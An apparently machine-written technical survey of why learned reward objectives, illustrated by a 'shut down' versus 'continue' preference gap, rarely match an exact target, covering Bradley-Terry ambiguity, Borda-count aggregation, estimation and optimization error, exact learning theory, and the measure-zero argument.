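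Without assumptions about a person's planner, meaning how they turn a reward function into behavior, any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because some planner would produce that behavior from that reward. For example, someone who gambles every weekend and loses money may enjoy gambling, may want money and misjudge the odds, or may want to lose money and have chosen an effective way to do it. Watching them in more situations would not show which explanation is right, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

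An observer who prefers the simplest explanation can still get a person's goals wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, and some absurd ones contain almost nothing else. In one, the person has no goals and the planner is a list of their actions. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does. A realistic account of human goals and biases is longer than either. Reversing both the goals and the planner in that account gives an explanation of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and always plans badly.

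"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" acknowledges a weakness in its argument about simplicity. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The paper can only argue that "reasonable" languages don't behave this way. It concludes that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about goals or rationality that observation cannot supply. Bradley-Terry makes one when it assumes that judges tend to pick what they value more. If they tended to pick what they value less, the same comparisons would fit equally well with every score reversed.

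### Pooled judges and the Borda count

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons pooled from many judges, with no record of who made each one. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects the judges' choices but is missing from the model's input "hidden context." They prove that a model trained on such data ranks options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count, a quantity from voting theory, is the probability that a random judge prefers it to a random option, where comparing an option with itself counts as one half.

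When judges compare all pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores make each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equal to its observed win rate. The predicted rate rises with the option's score, so options that win more often get higher scores. How much each judge cares affects the scores only through how often they choose each option.

The following example uses the values from one of their proofs. Judges always pick the answer they value more.

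| Answer | Value to 60% of judges | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Answer A has more than twice the average value of B, and 60% of judges prefer A to B. The reward model still ranks B first, because B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 60%. The fitted scores are about 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C, so the model predicts that 54% of judges prefer B to A, and adding more judges would not change these scores.

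The result also depends on how often the judges see each option. In an example from Shirali and colleagues with two groups of judges and three responses, raising the third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They also estimated how much different political groups valued the answers to 1,519 Pew survey questions. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

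Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two rankings match if the judges' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, under a mild further condition. Average value isn't always the better target. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it can give a lot of influence to a few people with extreme preferences, which could be dangerous, and Borda count limits that influence. Shirali and colleagues defend average value because, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits their choices. Designers who want one of these targets but unknowingly train toward the other have an error that the training loss won't reveal.

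Hidden context can come from differences in labeling standards as well as differences between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons of chatbot answers, half labeled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, with nothing in the input to show which standard applied. They tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful response in 25% of pairs, compared with 52% for a model trained only on helpfulness and 4% for one trained only on harmlessness. However, the harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Another model learned a range of possible scores for each response, and ranking responses by the low end of that range reduced the rate to 13%. The researchers had relabeled half the data themselves to hide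 the standard, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary datasets.

### What richer data recovers

Pairwise comparisons from anonymous judges don't show what types of judge there are. Suppose half of a population ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50. The same is true if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Separate comparisons can't distinguish these populations, however many are collected, but one complete ranking from one judge can, because B is always in the middle in the first population and never in the second. *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) therefore argues for preferences over three options at a time, and Raheja and Pochhi state that identifying types requires rankings of three or more responses.

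Asking the same judge twice about one pair of options can help show why judges disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers three groups of judges that each split evenly. In the first, every judge has a fixed opinion, and half hold each view. In the second, every judge wavers and answers at random. In the third, no judge has a preference, but the form requires an answer. Two different judges disagree half the time in all three groups. A judge asked twice always gives the same answer in the first group, but gives a different answer half the time in the other two. Letting judges abstain then separates those who waver from those with no preference. The method assumes that a judge's two answers are independent given the judge's opinion. If a wavering judge remembers the first answer and repeats it, that judge will appear to have a fixed opinion.

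Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons cannot determine even the ranking of responses by average value. If two comparisons by the same person are linked, developers can estimate how much people differ and partly correct for it. If every type of judge labels every pair, developers can recover the average value exactly in the limit of unlimited data. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds that all types choose one response rather than all choosing the other equal the exponential of the sum of the types' value gaps between the two responses, so the unanimous cases determine the average gap. However, this method discards every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, this is unavoidable for methods that train a policy directly on such labels. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores uses all the data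 but takes more computation.

In a test with three simulated types, using the unanimous cases raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%.

Even when we know which judge made each comparison, we can infer how strongly a judge prefers one option only from how inconsistently they choose. A judge who always picks "shut down" might value it slightly more than the alternative or vastly more. The Bradley-Terry formula also treats consistent judges as if they care more, so averaging the fitted scores gives those judges extra weight.

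In the shutdown example, suppose a quarter of the judges favor "shut down" by a gap of 5 and the rest favor "continue" by a gap of 0.68, and that each follows Bradley-Terry exactly. Together they choose each option half the time, so with unlimited data the learned gap and the excess risk are both exactly 0. The judges' average gap, however, is 0.74 in favor of "shut down". If the quarter instead favored "continue" by 5 and the rest favored "shut down" by 0.68, the average would be 0.74 in favor of "continue", but the data and the learned gap would be the same. If the designers wanted the average, the learned gap is wrong in both cases despite the zero excess risk, and they could not learn even the direction of the error from more anonymous comparisons.

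## Estimation error and the difference between continuous and discrete targets

Unlike the errors in the previous section, estimation error shrinks as the number of judges grows. Whether it can reach zero depends on which values the target can take. If the shutdown gap can be any real number, adding judges brings the learned gap closer to the true one but makes an exact match less likely. A moderate number of judges can identify the true gap almost with certainty when it must be one of a few known values.

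### The shutdown gap after n judges

Suppose again that n judges each choose "shut down" or "continue" with probability one half, so the true gap is 0. If k of them choose "shut down," the best-fitting gap is

D = log(k / (n − k))

With 100 judges, a count of 55 to 45 gives a gap of 0.20.

Near an even split, the share k/n has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n), and a small change in the share changes the gap by about four times as much. The learned gap therefore has a standard error of about 2/√n. The excess loss is about D²/8, where D is the error in the learned gap. Since D² averages about 4/n, the expected excess loss is about 1/(2n).

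The learned gap is exactly 0 only when the judges split exactly in half, which cannot happen if n is odd. If n is even, the probability of an exact split is about √(2/(πn)).

| Judges | Standard error of the gap | Expected excess loss (nats) | Chance of a gap of exactly 0 | Chance of a gap within 0.01 of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 8% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 0.8% | 38% |
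| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.0000005 | 0.08% | over 99.9999% |

With 100 judges, the smallest possible nonzero gaps are about 0.04 from 0. With 10,000 judges, they are about 0.0004 from 0. As the number of judges grows, the spacing between possible values shrinks faster than the estimate's typical range, so the range contains more of them and each one, including 0, becomes less likely. Adding judges therefore helps when a gap of 0.01 is acceptable, but it makes a gap of exactly 0 less likely.

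The estimate can match the true gap exactly here only because the true probability, one half, is a rational number. If the true gap were 1, the odds of choosing "shut down" would be e, which is irrational. The observed odds, k/(n − k), are always a ratio of whole numbers, so no sample could give a gap of exactly 1.

The designers also couldn't tell whether they had an exact match. If 10,000 judges split evenly, the 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about −0.04 to 0.04. Narrowing the interval to ±0.001 would take about 15 million judges, and even then the true gap could easily be 0.0001.

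### The same rate in larger tables

The excess loss of 1/(2n) is a special case of a formula that Barkeshli and colleagues derive for a learner that estimates probabilities by counting. With V possible outcomes and n observations,

expected loss = entropy + (V − 1)/(2n) + smaller terms

This loss has the form E + B/n, where E is the floor and n is the amount of data. The formula assumes some adjustment for outcomes missing from the sample, which would otherwise get a probability of zero and could make the loss infinite. The true probabilities don't affect the main data term, B/n, because a lopsided split makes the gap between the two outcomes' log-probabilities harder to estimate, but each error in that gap adds less to the loss.

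Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on random walks on a graph with 8,192 nodes and 53,292 links. The learner needs a separate table of probabilities for each node, and the data term is about 49,000/n, so a learner that counts transitions would need about 49 million steps to get within 0.001 nats of the irreducible loss. The transformers improved more slowly, with their reducible loss falling with data at an average exponent of 0.75 instead of 1. At that rate, cutting the reducible loss tenfold takes about 22 times as much data.

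### Choosing from a finite list

Now suppose the designers know that the true gap is −1, 0 or 1. The learner picks whichever of these values makes the judges' answers most probable, which is 0 when between about 38% and 62% of them choose "shut down." If the true gap is 0, the learner picks the wrong value about 1.2% of the time with 100 judges, and less than one time in a trillion with 1,000. If the learner weren't limited to these three values, its estimate from 1,000 judges would be exactly 0 only 2.5% of the time.

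Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, prove a general bound for predictions and outcomes between 0 and 1, with squared error as the loss. The learner chooses from M candidates the one with the lowest average loss on n random examples. If g is the difference in risk between the best candidate and the next best, the chance of a wrong choice is at most

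M · exp(−n g² / 8)

The bound comes from comparing the best candidate with each of the others. Noise can make a worse candidate look better on a few examples, but the average difference in loss over many examples is usually close to the true difference, which is at least g. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely an average is to be far from its expected value, bounds the chance of an error as large as g/2 by exp(−ng²/8). Adding this bound over all the candidates gives the formula, which holds even when the labels are noisy and the best candidate is imperfect.

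The learner needs much more data to separate candidates that are close together. If the possible gaps were −0.001, 0 and 0.001, it would need about 400 million judges to reduce the chance of a wrong choice to one in a million. Halving the spacing quadruples the number of judges needed, and the real numbers have no minimum spacing.

The list must also contain the true value. If the true gap is 0.1 and the list is −1, 0 and 1, adding judges makes the learner more likely to choose 0. The estimation error disappears, but an approximation error remains. The same happens if designers let the estimate take any value and then round it to the nearest whole number.

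The learner also has to choose one candidate rather than average them. Exponential weights, a common method, averages the candidates' predictions and gives exponentially less weight to those with higher losses on the sample. Their weights shrink quickly with more data but never reach zero. If the best candidate is exactly right and all the others are too high on some input, the average is always slightly too high there. Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that the excess risk in such a case is above zero for every sample.

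However, averaging has better worst-case guarantees. For methods that choose a single candidate, the worst-case expected excess risk falls no faster than √(log M / n), up to a constant, while the best averaging methods achieve log M / n. The worst case for choosing is this slow because the hardest problem can change with the sample size, its top candidates becoming harder to tell apart as n grows. On any fixed problem, the chance of a wrong choice still falls exponentially. Q-aggregation has both advantages for finite lists. Designers usually don't know g, so they can't calculate how many examples their problem needs.

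### Three rates of learning

Exact recovery is sometimes possible even with infinitely many candidates. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) study how fast the expected error of learning yes-or-no rules from noiseless labels falls on any fixed problem as the number of examples, n, grows. They prove that, apart from trivial cases, every set of rules has one of three best possible rates: exponential, proportional to 1/n, or arbitrarily slow.

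When a learner chooses from a finite list of rules, the chance that an imperfect rule fits every example falls exponentially with the number of examples. A rule that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits all n random examples with probability (1 − ε)^n. Suppose there are 1,000 rules and every imperfect one is wrong on at least 1% of inputs. The chance that any imperfect rule fits all the examples is at most 4.3% after 1,000 examples and about two in a million after 2,000.

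A threshold rule, which labels a number "yes" if it is at least t and "no" otherwise, shows how discrete and continuous targets differ. If t and the inputs are whole numbers, the learner makes no more errors once it has seen the inputs nearest the boundary on both sides. The chance that it hasn't seen them falls exponentially with the number of examples, n. If t can be any real number and the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, there is always a gap between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes." This gap averages about 0.002 with 1,000 examples, and the expected error shrinks only in proportion to 1/n.

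The exponential rate is possible when there is no infinite tree of yes-or-no questions in which every finite sequence of answers fits some rule. Thresholds on the real line have such a tree, because the questions can start at ½, move to ¼ or ¾, and keep halving the remaining interval. No such tree exists for thresholds at positive whole numbers, since a single "yes" leaves only finitely many possible thresholds and the questions after it must run out.

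Learning is slowest when the target could be any possible rule. Some learners' errors tend to zero on every problem, but no learner can guarantee a rate. For any proposed rate, however slow, there is a problem on which the learner's error repeatedly exceeds that rate.

*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extends the theory to noisy labels and finds four possible rates. Only finite lists keep the full exponential rate.

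| Set of rules | Rate with noiseless labels | Rate with noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| A finite list | Exponential | Exponential |
| Thresholds at positive whole numbers | Exponential | Just short of exponential |
| Thresholds anywhere on the real line | 1/n | Faster than 1/√n, by no guaranteed amount |
| All rules | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

### Being right on every input

These rates describe average error, which leaves out inputs that never occur. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argue that AI systems need a stricter standard for deductive reasoning, where a single wrong step can invalidate the conclusion. They propose exact learning, a term from earlier work by Dana Angluin, which requires a system to be right on every valid input. Their criterion replaces average loss with worst-case loss:

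L\*(θ) = the largest expected loss of the model θ on any input x

The expectation is only over randomness in the label. For a yes-or-no rule with noiseless labels and a loss of 1 for each mistake, L\* is 0 if the rule is right everywhere and 1 if it is wrong anywhere. L\* also equals the highest average loss that any distribution of inputs can produce, so a system with a worst-case loss of zero stays correct however the distribution of its inputs changes.

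The number of random examples needed depends on how rarely two possible rules disagree. If they disagree on a share q of inputs, a sample of n examples contains no disagreement with probability (1 − q)^n, which is at least 1 − nq. When the sample contains no disagreement, both rules produce the same labels, so the learner returns the same answer whichever rule is true, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them. With fewer than 1/(2q) examples, at least half of samples contain no disagreement, so for at least one of the two rules the learner fails at least a quarter of the time.

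In a larger set of rules, the two rules that disagree least often determine this minimum. If the set is finite, multiplying the minimum by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of rules gives enough examples.

Suppose two possible objectives differ only on shutdown, and one comparison in a million concerns shutdown. Then no learner can reliably tell the two objectives apart with fewer than 500,000 random comparisons, even if the judges never make mistakes.

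György and colleagues also give an example with evenly distributed inputs and simple rules. The input is a string of d bits, and each half represents a whole number. One rule outputs "yes" if the left number is greater than or equal to the right, and the other only if it is strictly greater. Both are linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Their outputs differ only when the two numbers are equal, which happens with probability 2^(−d/2) for a random string. Distinguishing them reliably therefore takes on the order of 2^(d/2) random examples.

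With 64 bits, the rules disagree on one input in 4.3 billion, and the theorem gives a minimum of about 2.1 billion examples. The average error becomes small with far fewer examples. By a standard bound, a linear classifier that fits all n examples has an average error at most on the order of d·log(n)/n, which is roughly one in a thousand for a million examples. A learner that has narrowed the choice to these two rules is wrong on at most one input in 4.3 billion, but it may still have the wrong rule.

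### Learners with no preference between the rules

The theorem guarantees only that a learner will fail on at least one of the two rules. For example, a program that always returns "greater than or equal" needs no data if that rule is correct. György and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about how a given learner performs on a particular rule. It applies to symmetric learners, for which transforming the training data in a certain way transforms the learned rule in the same way. The input distribution must have the same symmetry.

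An ordinary feedforward network trained by gradient descent, which adjusts parameters step by step to reduce the loss, treats all input positions alike. If its last layer starts from random values distributed symmetrically around zero, it also treats the two labels alike. Swapping the left and right numbers and then reversing every label turns "greater than or equal" into "strictly greater," so such a network is equally likely to fail on either rule. With fewer than 2^(d/2)/2 random examples, it fails to learn "greater than or equal" at least a quarter of the time.

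Transformers don't treat input positions alike, but György and colleagues state that a similar result applies to them because they initially treat all tokens alike and all labels alike. Swapping the 0s and 1s reverses the order of the two numbers, and swapping the labels as well again turns one rule into the other.

Developers can reduce the number of examples a network needs by building in a preference, but they must know which preference is right. György and colleagues point out that natural language systems have to be flexible, and flexible learners tend to have many symmetries.

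### Choosing the examples

Both theorems assume independent random examples. A teacher who knows the right rule can choose much more informative ones. György and colleagues prove that any linear classifier on a finite set of d-dimensional inputs can be taught exactly with at most 2d + 2 chosen examples, provided the learner is a maximum-margin classifier, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. For 64-bit inputs, 130 chosen examples are enough, compared with a minimum of 2.1 billion random ones.

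This small number of examples is enough because the maximum-margin classifier's boundary depends only on the inputs nearest to it. For "greater than or equal," these are pairs of equal numbers and pairs in which the left number is smaller by one. The classifier's weights are a combination of differences between "yes" and "no" examples near the boundary. A theorem of geometry shows that at most d + 1 of these differences are needed, and each uses two examples.

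The teacher has to select particular examples near the boundary. When György and colleagues instead drew examples at random from all the inputs nearest the boundary, the number of examples a maximum-margin classifier needed grew exponentially with the number of bits.

The teacher must also know the right rule and how the learner works. György and colleagues expect a multilayer network to do very poorly with a teaching set designed for a maximum-margin classifier. More powerful learners need larger teaching sets, which may be infeasible to compute. Even with a good teaching set, gradient descent can take a very long time to reach the exact rule.

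A teaching set for the shutdown gap needs only two comparisons, one with each answer, to make the best-fitting gap exactly 0. Designers can construct this set because they already know which gap they want, but they can't learn from it what real judges prefer. They also can't use this method to get exact values for objectives they can't specify in advance.

### Teaching a procedure step by step

Teachers can often specify a procedure such as addition completely. In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) teach networks the individual instructions of graph algorithms, such as finding the shortest path between two nodes. Every node averages the outputs of the same trained networks, then converts each average to 1 if it is at least zero and to 0 otherwise. An error in the average changes the result only if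 it moves the average across that threshold.

Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues prove that their system can run a large class of such algorithms without error, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The number of training examples needed grows in proportion to the size of each node's memory and messages and to the square of the maximum number of neighbors. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and limits on memory and on the number of neighbors.

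In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) train small networks to control a device that moves around an unlimited grid of symbols. The networks learn from complete records of what a correct program reads, writes and does next, but aren't shown the program's internal state. For binary addition, the researchers used 25 such records, with numbers of at most three digits. Trained networks then added numbers of up to 5,000 digits, which in one test took about 50 million correct actions in a row.

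The training data did not determine this result. Papazov and colleagues constructed a faulty program that matches the correct one at every step for numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on some longer ones. Even complete data on short numbers could not rule it out. Some of the larger networks had enough capacity to learn the faulty program, yet five of the six versions tested passed all the addition tests. The researchers think this happened because gradient-based training tends to find rules that generalize, but they don't yet know why it does or how reliably.

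They then converted trained networks into explicit programs with a finite number of internal states. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote proofs that these programs are correct for inputs of any length, and the researchers checked the proofs. Proving that the networks themselves are exact takes further assumptions, for instance that a network's internal values stay close to those of the explicit program however long it runs. Tests alone cannot establish exactness in general. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate, for every pair of programs of this kind, an input length up to which agreement guarantees agreement on all inputs.

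## Optimization error and the claim that training cannot hit an exact target

When one of two comparisons is answered "shut down" and the other "continue," the best-fitting shutdown gap is exactly 0. A training algorithm that stops before reaching that value leaves some optimization error. Some algorithms get ever closer to the best fit without reaching it, while others reach it in finitely many steps and stay there. This difference matters for the common argument that training can never produce an exactly right objective because one exact value among infinitely many has probability zero.

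### Methods that approach without arriving

For the learned gap D, one step of gradient descent is

D ← D − α × (slope of the loss at D)

where α is the step size. With the two comparisons above, the slope is ½ tanh(D/2), which is close to D/4 when D is small. A step size of 0.4 therefore multiplies a small gap by about 0.9 at each step. Cutting the gap to one ten-millionth of its size takes about 153 steps, since 0.9¹⁵³ is about 10⁻⁷. In exact arithmetic the gap never becomes 0, because a positive number times 0.9 is still positive.

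Gradient descent converges more slowly when the loss is flatter around its minimum. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) relates the rate to how steep the loss is nearby. If the loss curves upward like a parabola, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, but at flatter minima it may shrink only as an inverse power of the number of steps. For the loss x⁴ and a step size of 0.1, getting within 0.001 of the minimum takes about 1.25 million steps.

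Developers usually estimate the slope from a few random examples at a time, and the noise in these estimates keeps the parameter moving. Suppose each step uses one random judge from an evenly split pool. Even if the gap is exactly 0, the next answer moves it to α/2 or −α/2, where α is the step size. If α is fixed, the gap eventually fluctuates around 0 with a standard deviation of about √(α/2), which is 0.1 for α = 0.02 and 0.01 for α = 0.0002. Shrinking the steps over time lets the gap settle toward 0, but it generally still doesn't reach exactly 0. The noise disappears at the minimum only if one setting fits every example perfectly, which is impossible when judges give different answers to the same question.

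When the judges are unanimous, no finite gap is best, and the gap grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. With a step size of 1, it reaches about 13.8 after a million steps and 20.7 after a billion.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove a general version for linear classifiers. They assume that the data is linearly separable, meaning that some flat boundary puts every training example on the correct side. After t steps, the weights are

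w(t) = ŵ log t + remainder

where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction and, for almost all datasets, the remainder stays bounded. The loss falls as 1/t, but the direction of the weights, which determines every yes-or-no answer, approaches its limit only as 1/log t. Halving the error in the direction means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression at the Edge of Stability* (2023) finds the same rate for large constant step sizes.

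A classifier can give exactly the right answers long before its weights reach their limit, because many nearby weight directions produce the same answers. György and colleagues measured how long this takes for the rule "greater than or equal." They used a small teaching set for the maximum-margin classifier and simulated gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so that step size wouldn't matter. The classifier became exact, but the time it needed grew so quickly with the number of bits that they plotted it on an exponential scale. They suggest that more aggressive step sizes might help. Experiments in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) indicate that a similar speed-up may extend to neural networks.

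Training can also move a model away from an exact solution. György and colleagues describe an experiment by Guy Van den Broeck, who set a transformer's weights by hand to solve a logic problem exactly and then trained it on examples of the same problem. Next-token training could make the solution inexact. Even after every answer is right, more confident answers still lower the cross-entropy, and the weights that lower it on a particular sample may give wrong answers on other inputs. A loss that only counted mistakes would already be zero and would not change the weights, but it is very hard to minimize by gradient descent.

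Reinforcement learning has a similar problem when the agent chooses actions with a softmax. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that the shortfall in expected reward after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t and no faster, up to constant factors. This holds even if the algorithm knows the true slope at every step. For example, if one action earns 1, another earns 0, and the step size is 0.4, the probability of the worse action is about 1.25/t, or roughly one in a million after a million steps. Progress slows because the slope is proportional to that probability.

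Adding a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularization, makes the error shrink by a constant factor at each step again, but it also changes the target. With a bonus of strength 0.1, the best policy in this example still takes the worse action about once in 22,000 choices. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gets the faster rate without the bonus by changing the step size as training proceeds.

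| How the error shrinks | Where it happens | Extra work for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 0.9 per step | Gradient descent near a parabola-shaped minimum | 22 more steps |
| As 1/t | Softmax policy gradient with a constant step size | 10 times as many steps |
| As 1/log t | Direction of a linear classifier on separable data | The number of steps raised to the tenth power |
| Levels off above zero | Noisy slopes with a fixed step size | A step size 100 times smaller |

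### Methods that finish

The perceptron is also a linear classifier, but it changes its weights only after a mistake. It adds the misclassified example to the weights if the correct answer was "yes" and subtracts it if the correct answer was "no." If some boundary separates the examples with a margin of γ, and no example is longer than R, a classical theorem limits the number of mistakes to (R/γ)². With R = 1 and γ = 0.01, the perceptron makes at most 10,000 mistakes, however long it runs, and its weights stop changing after the last one.

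The theorem's limit on mistakes is finite but can still be too large to be useful. For a perceptron learning "greater than or equal" on two 32-bit numbers, the margin is so small that the limit is about 3 × 10²¹. The perceptron also stops at any boundary that fits its training examples, and that boundary may be wrong for new inputs.

Policy iteration finds an exactly optimal policy for an agent with finitely many states and actions, provided that the rewards and transition probabilities are known. It calculates the value of every state under the current policy, then switches to a better action wherever one exists. Each round strictly improves the policy or shows that it is already optimal. The algorithm must stop because it never returns to an earlier policy and there are finitely many to try. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, policies that always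 take the same action in the same state. The result is optimal for the reward that the designers supplied, so any error in a learned reward carries over to the policy.

A third way to reach the target exactly is to add a penalty with a sharp corner there. An L1 penalty adds λ|D| to the loss, and its corner at D = 0 can make 0 the exact minimum for a range of data. The usual algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step and then a proximal step, which moves the result toward 0 by αλ and stops at 0 rather than crossing it.

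Suppose 5,060 of 10,000 judges choose "shut down." Without a penalty, the best-fitting gap is 0.024. Now let λ = 0.01 and α = 4, and start from a gap of 0.03. The slope of the loss is σ(0.03) − 0.506, or about 0.0015, so the gradient step gives

0.03 − 4 × 0.0015 = 0.024

The proximal step can move this value by up to 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, which is more than enough to reach 0, so the new gap is exactly 0. The next update goes to 0.024 and back to 0, so the gap stays at 0.

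When the judges' true gap is 0, the estimated gap is exactly 0 in about 95% of samples of 10,000 judges with this penalty, compared with 0.8% without it. But the penalty also gives an estimate of exactly 0 about 69% of the time when the true gap is 0.03. It produces exact zeros because its designers chose to treat 0 as special. A penalty on |D − 1| would produce estimated gaps of exactly 1 in the same way.

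### Zeros that come from rounding

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a computed loss can be exactly 0 when the true loss is not. If a model gives the correct answer log-odds of m, its cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). When m is large enough, the computer rounds 1 + e⁻ᵐ to 1, and the computed loss is log(1) = 0.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) calls this softmax collapse. It also sets the slope to zero for the correct answer's score, though not for the other scores. In the paper's experiments with small networks on arithmetic tasks, performance on new examples stopped improving when the collapse began. This happened earlier with 32-bit numbers than with 64-bit numbers, which would make no sense if the networks had finished learning.

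Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculate the margin at which the loss rounds to zero. It is about 36.7 for 64-bit numbers, 16.6 for 32-bit numbers, and 5.5 for bf16, a 16-bit format. At the bf16 cutoff, the model still gives the wrong answers a combined probability of about 0.4%. In one of their 32-bit examples, the correct answer scores 9 and two wrong answers score −9. Standard software computes a loss of 0, but the true loss is about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

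The corrected formula avoids adding the tiny number to 1. In one test, standard training reached the cutoff, and then a sudden disruption cut accuracy on new examples from 61% to 23%. Training with the corrected formula went on to reach 85%. With weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, the margin in a similar task leveled off at about 18.4. That value depends on a small optimizer constant that developers normally leave at its default of 10⁻⁸. The final size of a gap can therefore depend on a software setting as well as the data.

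Rounding can also make a slope that should be zero come out nonzero. When developers train a "student" model to copy a "teacher," the slope of the loss should be zero once their scores match. Barron and colleagues show that standard software can compute a nonzero slope even then, which makes the student drift away from a perfect copy.

### The measure-zero argument

The argument that training cannot hit an exact target relies on measure, which generalizes length, area and volume. A line has zero area, so a dart thrown at random at a board has zero probability of landing exactly on a given line. Similarly, the weights that give a network one exact property may form a set of measure zero in the space of all possible weights. Training starts from random weights and adds noise along the way, so on this argument it has zero probability of landing in that set.

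A careful version of the argument must also rule out the possibility that training steers the weights into the thin set. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) supplies this step in its proof that a transformer almost never gives two different prompts exactly the same internal representation. The proof assumes smooth activation functions such as tanh or GELU, which make the difference between two representations an analytic function of the weights. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. One example of weights that give the two prompts different representations rules out the first possibility, so random starting weights produce a match with probability zero.

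They then prove that a gradient step can stretch or bend the distribution of possible weights but cannot squeeze a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume. The probability of a match therefore remains zero after any finite number of steps, even if an adversary chooses the training examples. Billions of tests on six language models found no matches.

The same reasoning applies to the shutdown gap, which is the score of "shut down" minus the score of "continue". In a smooth network, this gap is an analytic function of the weights, and it is not zero for all weights. After any finite number of ordinary gradient steps from a random start, the gap is exactly 0 with probability zero. The random start is enough to guarantee this, even if the judges and gradients have no noise.

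Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, extend the claim about gradient steps to networks with ReLU units, for almost all step sizes. In one exception they give, part of the loss has the form θ². A step size of 0.25 halves θ there, but a step size of 0.5 sends every θ on that part to exactly 0 in one step. Such an exception requires the step size to match the curvature of the loss exactly.

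In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) applies the measure-zero argument to AI safety in general, comparing finding a safe system by training to "trying to hit an infinitely thin target." Yao claims that the safe settings of a ReLU network have zero volume, that almost every training path misses them, and that safe behaviors are a vanishing share of all possible behaviors.

Yao's proof that the set of safe networks has zero volume has a serious gap. It relies on finding a small change in the weights that makes a safe network unsafe. Such a change exists for networks at the edge of the safe set, but a network that is safe by some margin stays safe under small enough changes. Yao's simulation is also evidence against this claim. Of 50,000 randomly drawn linear policies, about 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 1%. If the safe set had zero volume, random draws would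 almost surely never land in it.

### Thin targets that attract training

Training can converge to a target that has zero volume. The minimum of x² is a single point, yet gradient descent with a suitable step size approaches it from every starting point. Each step leaves some error, but the limit is exactly 0. The chance of converging to a target depends on how many starting points lead to it, and that number can be large even when the target has zero volume.

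Lee and colleagues make this distinction precise. They prove that gradient descent from a random start, with small enough steps, almost surely avoids strict saddles. These are points where the slope is zero but the loss curves downward in at least one direction. Their example is the loss

f(x, y) = ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y²

which has a saddle at (0, 0) and minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). All three are single points with zero area. With small steps, gradient descent reaches the saddle only from starts exactly on the x-axis, where y = 0. From other nearby starts, it moves away from the saddle and toward one of the minima. The measure-zero property that matters here belongs to the set of starting points, and it is the saddle that training almost never finds.

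For some models, training finds a global minimum. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) proves this for deep linear networks from almost all starting points. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) notes that almost sure convergence can still be slow.

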